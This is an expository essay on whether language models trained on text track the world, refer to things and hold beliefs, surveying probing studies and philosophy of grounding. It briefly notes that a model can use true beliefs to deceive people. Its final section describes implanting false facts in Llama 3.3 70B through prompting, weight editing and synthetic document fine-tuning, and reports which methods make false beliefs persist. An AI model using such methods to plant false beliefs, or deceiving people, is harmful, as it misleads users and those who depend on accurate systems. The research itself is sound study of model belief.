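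The geography may still be real. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) explains why static vectors contain it. The paper proves that if how often two words appear together depends only on the distance between the things they name, their vectors will form a matching shape: a circle for the months, an open curve for historical years and a rough map for places. Large language models show the same shapes. The months still form a circle after every instance of two months appearing together is deleted, because the use of hundreds of other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also depends on the time of year. Such indirect evidence isn't always enough. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, traditional word-vector methods needed the names of cities to appear together, though another method didn't.

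Barenholtz's criticism counts against inferring an elaborate world model from a successful probe, but text does preserve geography, and even a crude method can recover some of it. Later tests should use his baseline. For example, *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) recovers approximate positions from a newer Google model, but its inputs named the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", and the country accounts for most of the score.

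### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a model that predicts well must have a coherent map. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn and usually found a valid route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others. Models trained on efficient routes also did much worse when the researchers forced them to take a few detours.

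In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues did something similar with planets. They trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation. But the formula that best fitted its force predictions was meaningless and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

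These results are compatible with the Othello experiments. A model learns as much structure as its training sequences require. Random Othello games reach unusual positions, so shortcuts fail, whereas sensible taxi routes rarely leave the main paths. Ordinary text falls somewhere between the two. Unlike a list of planetary positions, it also contains the inverse-square law itself, which Newton wrote down and thousands of textbooks repeat. A language model can therefore learn to state the law correctly without working it out from orbits. It may still not apply the law consistently, and Vafa's experiments give some reason to test that separately.

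### Colour, smell and movement

Text-trained models also pick up some of the structure of perception. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour terms in the internal states of BERT, an early language model, partly matched a standard model of colour space. Marjieh and colleagues later asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other stimuli described in writing. The ratings correlated with people's in all six domains tested, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the colour ratings. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because people also write about the colour wheel, and a model may have learned from a painting manual that orange lies between red and yellow.

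Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked models to rate about 4,442 words on many scales that people had already used to rate the same words. Some scales, such as how emotionally arousing a word is, have little to do with the senses. Others concern a particular sense, such as smell, or the movement of a body part. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the models' ratings were most like people's on the non-sensory scales, less so on the sensory ones and least on the motor ones. Ratings from GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, were closer to people's than those from the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The images may explain this, but GPT-4 was also a later and generally stronger model than GPT-3.5.

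The results fall in the order one would expect if text were the limiting factor, because people often write about whether something is frightening or pleasant but seldom about which muscles they use to open a jar.

The leading models of 2026 still differ from people, though less obviously. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The researchers also checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same words. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38 and GPT-5.4's was 0.30, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. Larger models weren't reliably better.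 But when the researchers asked for ratings of other words on 14 scales, the best models came within about 0.1 of the human level. Much of the relevant information had therefore reached the models, even though it didn't affect their free associations the way it affects ours.

### What people born blind learn from talk

People born blind also learn about appearance partly from language. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults knew about how common animals look. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture, and disagreed most about colour.

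That is surprising if blind people learn appearance mainly from descriptions, because colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to describe. Bedny's group concluded that blind people infer much of what they know about appearance. Anyone who knows that a creature is a bird can infer that it has feathers and two legs, but not that it is pink. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied that the statistics of ordinary language could account for much of this knowledge, even without explicit descriptions. Both explanations could be right, since a learner could get the categories from language and then reason from them.

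In 2021, a second study from Bedny's group tested knowledge of colour facts separately from understanding of colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Blind people had learned a good theory of colour from talk, but fewer of the arbitrary facts.

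A language model's strength is probably the amount of text it reads. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, a thousandth or less of what a large model reads. Even the colour of a stop sign comes up many times in the model's text. Studies of blind people show that language can make up for one missing sense, but they don't show that it can make up for all of them, because blind people still touch and hear animals, move around and ask questions when they are confused.

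### Whether different models converge

If text and images both carry traces of the same world, models trained on each might develop similar internal structure. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Using captioned pictures, they compared each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The two sets overlapped more as the language models got better. They argued that if increasingly capable models converge on one structure, the most likely explanation is that the world itself has that structure.

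As Huh and colleagues acknowledged, though, the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić raised a more serious criticism by showing that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. This is the kind of information that word counts preserve best, but it falls well short of a common model of reality.

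Some of the agreement also has a simpler explanation. People look at pictures before they write captions, so similar captions tend to go with similar pictures. Language models train on overlapping text. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and suggested that shared training data and similar post-training were partly responsible. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

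### What never reaches the page

Writing carries only a small part of what people perceive. Xie and Alanwar collect estimates that the senses take in around a billion bits per second, while speech conveys about 39. They give the example of a parlour game in which one player describes a picture and another tries to draw it. The drawing is usually recognisable but never matches the original. A reader can learn from the word "car" that there is a box on four wheels, but not the exact curve of the bonnet. Writers also mean different things by the same word. One study that Xie and Alanwar cite found between 5 and 13 distinguishable meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that everyone shared their own.

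People also leave out what they expect their readers to know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted verbs in a very large collection of text and found "murdered" several times as often as "blinked". Someone who judged how often things happen from these counts would conclude that people murder more often than they blink. A model can partly correct for this because its training text also includes biology textbooks and crime statistics, but only where somebody had a reason to write the ordinary fact down.

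Text preserves the least about small and obscure places, and most kitchens in La Paz have never appeared in print. Llama 2 scored 0.36 for New York City and 0.91 for the world, which reflects how little most people write about a particular school or bridge. In the newspapers Louwerse and Zwaan studied, the cities mentioned least often also tended to be the hardest to place.

Text also leaves out whatever has changed since it was written. Air pressure in La Paz varies slightly with the weather, and the boiling point of water varies with it. The model can give the usual boiling point and explain why today's might differ slightly, but it can't determine whether today's is higher or lower without a current barometer reading.

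## How a model's internal states can refer to things

The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but nobody thinks they mean anything. Cojocariu (2026) uses this example in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* to show that carrying information is not enough for meaning. A language model could therefore hold a fairly good record of where cities are without any of its internal states being about a city. Philosophers disagree about what else meaning requires and whether a text-only model can meet that requirement.

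The *symbol grounding problem*, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990, is to explain how symbols that a machine handles only by their shape could mean something in their own right, and not just to the people who read the output. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would face a similar problem, because each string of characters would lead only to other strings and never to the things they refer to. Harnad argued that some symbols have to connect to the senses. A child who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description, but she could not have learned everything from descriptions.

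Language models work with vectors of numbers instead of symbols, and training adjusts the vectors to fit how people use words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that vectors face the same difficulty, because numbers that relate only to other numbers seem no more connected to the world than the characters in the dictionary.

### Putnam's machine and the octopus

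In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a machine that talks about apples so well that nobody can tell it from a person. It has no sense organs and can only produce words. If two such machines talked to each other, they would keep talking about apples even after every apple in the world had vanished.

1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if the speaker's use of it depends causally on such things in the right way.
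2. The machine cannot perceive apples or do anything with them.
3. Its makers have seen apples, but that link is too weak, because the machine would talk in the same way if apples ceased to exist.
4. So the machine's word "apple" does not refer to apples.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reach a similar conclusion from different premises. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the cable between two castaways and learns to imitate them. Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable in language, such as ink or pixels, and *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. The octopus receives only form. They argue that no amount of form reveals the relation, so the octopus can't learn what the messages mean.

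They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Current models answer such questions quite sensibly, so the prediction was wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore use a version in which the castaways may never notice the switch. Many people still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing in themselves, and if they are right, fluent answers can't show whether a model refers to anything.

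A trained model has a closer connection to apples than premise 3 allows. If there had never been any apples, people would have written different texts, and training would have produced different weights. Putnam's other complaint applies, because a text-only model would not detect the change if apples disappeared. But sailors who had not heard that the dodo was extinct could still talk about dodos. Failing to detect such a change means failing to track the facts, but it doesn't seem to stop a word from referring.

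### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model receives more than form. When a student writes "Peano", the name refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano even if she knows almost nothing about him, because she got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to people who knew him. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, unlike a "Peano" that ants happened to trace in the sand, which would refer to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who knows about the world only from text. If Izzy reads about Peano and then writes about him, it is natural to say that Izzy's words refer to him.

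Izzy's case is good evidence that people can refer to things they have only read about, but it is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a person and presumably intends to write about the man in the text. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* bases an objection on this difference. The same expression can stand for different things on different occasions, and the speaker's intention determines which. Mexico, for example, also has a city called La Paz, which is by the sea. If a model has no intentions, nothing seems to determine which city its sentence is about.

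This objection has a partial reply. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. If a user mentions La Paz and the Andes, a good model will write about the Bolivian city and keep to it. One can dispute whether the internal state responsible for this is an intention, but it selects one of several places with the same name, which is part of what the objection says only intentions can do.

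Names that nobody has used before are harder to explain. In *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from the idea that language models are like printing presses, which pass on content but can't create it. They argue that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from human text. But suppose a user describes the old kettle in her kitchen and the model starts calling it Hortensia. Nobody has used that name for that kettle before, so the name can't inherit its reference from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such cases would make sense if models had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own.

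The inheritance view also applies more directly to a model's words than to its internal states. A photocopied page about Peano refers to Peano, but nothing inside the photocopier does. Rhee makes the related objection that a historical chain of use does not explain how the model's internal organisation uses the inherited reference. So Mandelkern and Linzen give a good reason to think that a model's sentence containing "La Paz" is about La Paz, but we need a further argument to show that any state inside the model is about La Paz.

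### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that sceptics attach too much importance to reference. On the *conceptual-role* view, which they favour, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. To have the concept of an aunt, for instance, you have to connect it with the concepts of a parent and a sister. People also understand "perpetual motion machine", although there are none to refer to. If a model's internal states relate to one another much as our concepts do, on this view they have the same kind of meaning. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether they do, because the training objective doesn't settle it.

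Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of a word such as "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it allows. Such inferences aren't enough to determine what "La Paz" refers to. Newspaper word counts fit a map and its mirror image equally well, and in general a set of relations doesn't determine which things stand in them. Cojocariu compares a photograph of a cat with an indistinguishable picture from an image generator. The pictures have the same structure, but only the photograph shows an actual cat. Similarly, a match between a model's internal states and the world might not make those states refer to anything unless the world helped to produce the match.

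David Chalmers questions Harnad's assumption that meaning has to start with the senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) he discusses "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never had senses. An early example is the medieval philosopher Avicenna's floating man, who can't see, hear or feel anything but still knows that he exists. Such a being could perhaps also think about arithmetic. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses does not by itself show that an AI system lacks thought or understanding. This answers only the general objection that thought requires senses, because a system that can think about numbers can't necessarily think about La Paz. To do that, it needs some connection to the city.

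### Selection for carrying information

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer the most detailed account of such a connection. They begin by separating five things that researchers call "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "La Paz" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and stored perceptions or movements | "boiling" and the look of bubbles |
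| Relational | A word and other words | "kettle" and "water" |
| Communicative | The understanding of two speakers | Agreeing which La Paz they mean |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "La Paz" and its database entry |

Only referential grounding avoids Harnad's problem of symbols being defined only by other symbols. The other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations, without explaining how any of them refer to things in the world. This objection also applies to Harnad's own solution, because something must still make a stored image of bubbles an image of bubbles.

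The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes its conditions for referential grounding from *teleosemantics*, a group of theories that explain what a state is about in terms of its function. First, the state must carry information about the thing it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and the system must use that information. Second, the state must have survived some process of selection or learning because it carried that information.

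The history condition is meant to explain how a representation can be wrong. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and certain drawings make them respond where there is no edge. That counts as a mistake because evolution kept those cells for detecting edges, much as it kept hearts for pumping blood. Smoke wasn't selected to indicate fire, so smoke from a theatre's smoke machine isn't a false statement about a fire.

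A text-only model meets the information condition indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because a similar chain of people connects us to it.

The history condition is harder to meet, because success in pretraining depends only on the text. The model could still meet it by doing some further job through token prediction, and the account's clearest example comes from post-training. If the people who judge the model's answers always prefer those with more truth and fewer falsehoods, the internal states that survive this training are the ones that help the model answer accurately. Those states therefore have the function of carrying information about the world. The model may still be wrong quite often, but its answers now have to meet a standard outside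 language, which is what matters on this account.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model has meaning, when pretraining produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate matters, and that quite simple animals have states that represent things. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, makes a different objection, that this kind of training mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations much as they were. Those representations could still acquire a function from the training, since a state can acquire one by surviving selection unchanged. But someone would have to show that the training would have changed them if they had been inaccurate.

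Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining alone. A model can save capacity by tracking the situation behind the words, as with the diaries from La Paz. Their main example is the network that learned the state of an Othello board from lists of moves, and they limit the claim to restricted domains like this one. They also suggest that a prompt can set a task about the world. When researchers gave a model a few colour words with their coordinates in a colour space and asked it for the coordinates of others, the right answers depended on the colours themselves.

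Coelho Mollo and Millière's account has the strange consequence that two models with identical weights can differ in whether their states refer to anything. Suppose an untrained model's random starting weights happened to equal those of a fully trained one. The two would give identical answers about La Paz, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained model's states would refer to nothing, because they have no history. On this account, examining a model's answers and internal activity isn't enough to tell whether its states refer, because that also depends on how the model got its weights.

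### Cameras and bodies

If training for accuracy is enough, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that adding them is sufficient. CLIP was trained only to match pictures with their captions, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures and captions. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

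Coelho Mollo and Millière judge RT-2 differently. Its developers further trained a model that handled images and text to control a robot, so training was more likely to preserve states that helped the robot follow instructions. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe Google's Gemini Robotics in similar terms, and they now regard such systems as the most interesting cases.

### Truth or approval

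The step from human ratings to truth is the weakest part of the argument. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the states of a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what people believe, which may be false.

Cojocariu's discussion of frogs helps show why this is a serious problem. A frog's visual system triggers its tongue when a fly passes, and sometimes when a pellet does. Teleosemantics treats the response to the pellet as a mistake because catching flies is what kept the frog's ancestors alive. Now suppose a rater thinks that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, and so marks a false answer about its boiling point in La Paz as accurate. Pellets never fed a frog, but training reinforces whatever produced this false answer as much as it would have for a true one.

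Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this in their example by having the judges rank answers purely by how true they are. Real raters come closer to doing that if they look things up. Where raters are mostly right, the facts help explain their beliefs, and therefore which states survive. This makes the post-training argument fairly convincing for well-known, easily checked facts, but much less so for claims raters often get wrong.

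Pretraining raises a similar dispute over whether a state can be about a thing when success never depended on the thing itself. The visual cortex gets all its information about the scene through the retina, yet we say that its cells detect edges in the scene, not patterns on the retina. One could likewise say that a state that helps predict texts about La Paz is about the city's altitude, which influenced those texts. But an animal that misses a real edge can trip over it, whereas the pretraining score depends only on text.

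Cojocariu thinks not. He says that a model gets its connection with the world from its raters, whereas a frog's survival depends on its own dealings with flies. He also distinguishes causal coupling from causal ancestry. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it switches off when the fly goes away. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's weights, but nothing in the model changes when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of words such as "heavy" and "outside" soon shifts, because gravity is weaker and the air outside would kill them. The model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' writing.

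The advice in the Mars example would be deadly, and it is good evidence that a text-only model fails to track its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the model's states refer to nothing. Cojocariu himself compares the model to a map of Earth, and such a map is still about Earth when someone uses it on Mars. Our thoughts about Napoleon also refer to him, even though they don't vary with anything he is doing now.

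The point about borrowing is harder to dismiss. People borrow their thoughts about uranium from others, but they also have many thoughts that rest on their own perception, and a text-only model has no thoughts of that kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on others is a substantial difference.

Cojocariu would not accept these replies, because by grounding he means something that organisms achieve by living among things, as a cat does with mice. Language only coordinates with it afterwards. He adds that no test conducted in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that had merely mastered language well enough. If grounding requires lived experience, a text-only model presumably lacks it, but its states might still be about La Paz in the thinner sense that Coelho Mollo and Millière have in mind.

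### Getting round the problem

Other critics accept that models produce useful statements about the world but explain this without saying that the models refer. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare two ways of answering a question. A person can read reliable sources and draw conclusions, or she can ask a model and interpret its reply. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideal reader could draw from the sources, and let P_AI(h) be the set of claims that people would take from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

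P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that it contains no claim that the ideal reader could not have drawn. Any other claim is a *hallucination*. If the sources support 87 °C for La Paz and the model gives 92 °C, the answer fails the test. People can also learn from experience, for instance by putting a thermometer in a pan, and the model's route has no equivalent step. Floridi and his co-authors conclude that models don't solve the symbol grounding problem but circumvent it, by exploiting content that people have already grounded.

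Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a text-only model has no direct access to the world, so the disagreement is about whether indirect access is enough for reference. The formula can't settle that, because this framework already assumes that meaning comes from the user, which is the point in dispute. It treats the model's output as a sequence of tokens that becomes a claim about the world only when a user interprets it.

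Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, compares a language model to a scientific model or a city map and asks what it represents. He answers that it represents a class of appropriate texts, which the developers define by choosing the data and fine-tuning the model. On this view, a chat with a model is a kind of fiction in which the model helps the user imagine how a suitable conversation would go, and any link to the world comes from the user's imagination. He considers it a misuse to take the output as a direct description of the world, like using a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels.

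He gives three reasons, which he admits are open to debate. First, tokens are often fragments of words, as when software splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and a fragment of a word doesn't stand for part of what the word stands for. Second, developers train the models on text, but would have used data about the world if they had wanted a model of the world. Third, developers call the results language models.

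None of these points is decisive. The letters of "Paris" don't stand for parts of Paris either, but the whole word refers to the city. Measurements are also records that people and instruments produce, so the contrast between text and data about the world isn't sharp. And what something is called proves little about what it is. Ruyant's conclusion may also be compatible with that of Coelho Mollo and Millière, because he asks what people may properly use the whole model to learn about, while they ask what particular states inside it are about. A system could be a model of appropriate text and still contain a state that refers to La Paz, because keeping track of La Paz is one way to produce appropriate text.

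### What reference leaves open

Teleosemantics sets a fairly low standard for reference. A reader of the blog post objected that it would also cover simple industrial controllers, which engineers tune until their internal states guide successful behaviour. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't offer grounding as evidence of understanding. A cell that detects edges, for example, represents them without knowing anything about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's states may track features of the world that don't match human concepts, in which case the state behind the word "altitude" might be about something slightly different from altitude.

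A state that refers to something can be right or wrong about it. A model that gives 100 °C as water's boiling point in La Paz has made a mistake about La Paz only if it has represented La Paz. But reference doesn't make a belief justified, as with William's coin, or keep it up to date, as with the bus timetable in La Paz. Floridi and his co-authors use a definition of hallucination under which a model can hallucinate a claim that happens to be true, or repeat a false one from its sources without hallucinating.

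## When an internal state counts as a belief

A state can refer to La Paz without being a belief about it. People can wonder whether water boils at a lower temperature there, suppose that it does for the sake of argument, or write a story in which it does, all without thinking it is true. Similarly, a text-only model might only predict what people would say about boiling water, or play a character who talks about it, and never take any claim to be true.

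In a 2022 passage quoted by Herrmann and Levinstein, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan holds that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply, by analogy with natural selection, that a system shaped for another goal may still track the truth as a means to that goal. This shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers may find nothing inside a model that counts as one.

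### Four standards

Economists can find out what a person believes by paying her for accurate forecasts. In one scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, she names a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. On average, she earns most by naming the probability she assigns to the claim. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can record every number that a model computes, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false. They set four standards that such a state can meet to varying degrees.

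*Accuracy* means that the state marks most claims correctly in areas where the facts are settled and the model had good material to learn from. Researchers can test this with the claim that water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz than at sea level, but not with a disputed theory in economics. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the marks be reasonable given the training text, since a trainer who controls all the text could trick a model into terrible beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models perform well. They don't require every belief to be true. Accuracy on settled claims helps researchers find the state, which may still mark other claims wrongly.

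*Coherence* requires the marks to be consistent with each other. If a model marks the La Paz claim as true, it should also mark "Water boils at a higher temperature at sea level than in La Paz" as true, and the denial of either claim as false. The marks should also be consistent for combined claims, such as "Water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz than at sea level, and Paris is in France".

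*Uniformity* requires the model to mark truth in the same way across subjects, whether a claim is about boiling points, cities or novels. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard partly for the convenience of researchers. A model that marked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use what they learned about its beliefs on physics to identify its beliefs on anything else.

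*Use* requires the mark to affect what the model writes, in the way a belief would. If a user asks how long to boil potatoes in La Paz, the model should recommend more time than at sea level. If researchers change the mark from true to false, the advice should get worse. Use is harder to test in general because the right effect depends on what the model is doing, and a model can use true beliefs to deceive people as well as to inform them.

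None of these standards is enough alone. In the sentences that researchers can use for testing, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A state that recorded one of those properties would look accurate and fairly coherent. The La Paz claim helps separate truth from popular opinion. Most Americans in Pew's survey didn't know about the effect of altitude, so a state that recorded what most Americans think would not mark the claim true. The claim doesn't help separate truth from what textbooks say, which would require claims that researchers know the textbooks get wrong.

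### Representations without settled dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question in two and first ask whether language models represent the world. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation: internal states should carry information, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. They argue that language models meet all five. One of their main examples is the network that learned Othello from lists of moves, because its record of the board carries information and affects its next move.

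Nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. Someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. A chatbot acts mostly by producing sentences, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether its sentences are stable enough that the best explanation for them is that it is pursuing a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who suspects that the answers are only predictions of what a person would say.

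The case for representation is therefore stronger than the case for belief. The case for representation also concerns *activations*, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text. When the model isn't processing text about La Paz, it has no activations about the city, only weights that would produce them. People also believe things they aren't thinking about, so this need not rule out belief. But a standing belief in a model, if there is one, is then a disposition of the weights, which researchers can observe only by prompting the model.

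### Searching for a "true" direction

A model computes its prediction in stages, called layers, and at each layer it has a long list of activations for every token. A linear probe for truth looks for a direction in the space of these numbers along which true sentences lie at one end and false ones at the other. Researchers give the model sentences whose truth they already know and record the activations at the last token of each. They then fit the formula

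P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is the direction, and b is a constant. The fitting adjusts w and b until the formula gives high values for true sentences and low values for false ones.

Imagine a model with only two activations, for which the fitting produces w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5. The researchers then test the La Paz claim, which they did not use for fitting, and record activations of (2.8, 0.9). The score w·h + b is 5.6 − 0.9 − 2.5 = 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90. When they replace "lower" with "higher", the activations are (1.4, 1.6), the score is −1.3 and the probability falls to 0.21. The probe receives only the activations, so if it can sort many new sentences correctly, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth.

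In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to separate true sentences from false ones very well, though they used a small neural network rather than a single direction. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that even for statements about cities, the direction that separated true from false could differ between positive and negative phrasings. This counts against uniformity, at least the simple kind that a single direction would provide.

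A probe can fail because researchers trained it badly or because the model has no consistent record of truth to find. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by both training and testing new probes on each kind of altered sentence. They used ten models and more than 2,000 probes. The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have").

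Haller and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the scores on simple, unaltered statements were at least 0.96. Scores fell as the statements became less like familiar text, as measured by the probability the model assigned to their wording. This happened with every model family and every set of questions, including questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Scores fell fastest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, although a different method, which asks the model outright whether a statement is true, became slightly more robust with size.

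Negation did not reduce performance once the probes had trained on negated sentences, so the earlier failure seems to have been a fault of the probes. The other results are harder to interpret. Typing errors and stray punctuation may have prevented the model from understanding the sentences, just as a person may be unable to make out a badly garbled sentence about La Paz and still keep her belief about La Paz. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, because they are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning. The translation results are stronger evidence for their conclusion that the knowledge is shallow. The separation between true and false sentences dropped sharply after translation, even though the translated sentences were no more improbable to the model than the originals. Errors in the machine translation may have contributed to the drop.

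Probes show that models often distinguish true statements from false ones internally, but probing isn't yet a reliable way to find out what a model believes. Even with a perfect probe, we would still need to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Implanting false facts

Researchers can also study belief by trying to create one. If they teach a model something false, they know where the idea came from and can see how far it spreads into the rest of the model's behavior. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods.

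The simplest method was prompting, in which the researchers put the false account into the instructions that precede a conversation. They also edited the weights directly with AlphaEdit, which locates a stored association in one layer and rewrites it, for example changing the capital of France to Rome. The most laborious method was *synthetic document fine-tuning*. Another language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

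The facts were of four degrees of plausibility. The last column of the table describes the models trained on documents.

| Kind of false fact | Number | Example | How well it took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way under scrutiny |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four | Held up under challenge |
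| Event shortly before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voted in 2022 to remove abortion protections | Held up, and some were hard to tell from knowledge internally |
| Event after the data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariffs within days | Held up, and hardest to tell from knowledge internally |

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether a model would use an implanted fact without being asked about it. In one case, they implanted the claim that cakes bake best at 450 °F, rather than the usual 350 °F, and asked the model to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that believes the claim should account for the higher temperature's effect on the ovens. Models that got their false facts from documents or prompts usually reasoned from them in such estimates, but directly edited models mostly didn't. Training on many kinds of document made a model much better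 at applying the fact elsewhere than training on paraphrases of a single account did, though only slightly better at answering direct questions.

The researchers then challenged the models' false claims. In the Kansas example, they told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The prompted model corrected itself and said, accurately, that voters had defeated the amendment. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and it kept to this claim when another language model argued against it over several turns. Letting a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering also made little difference. A model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of runs. In one run, it noted that 350 °F is common advice for cakes and still settled on 450 °F.

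Implanted claims that contradicted basic science held up much less well. The trained models often asserted them when asked a simple question, but did not reliably choose them when shown the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was right. The models also abandoned a false claim far more often when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The best predictor of how well a claim could be implanted was the probability the original model gave to the false answer, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. A likely explanation is that much of what a model has read about orbits and tides depends on the inverse-square law, whereas little else depends on a vote in Kansas. The study did not test the claim that water boils at a higher temperature in La Paz, but that would probably be hard to implant too, because it conflicts with what the model has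 learned about air pressure.

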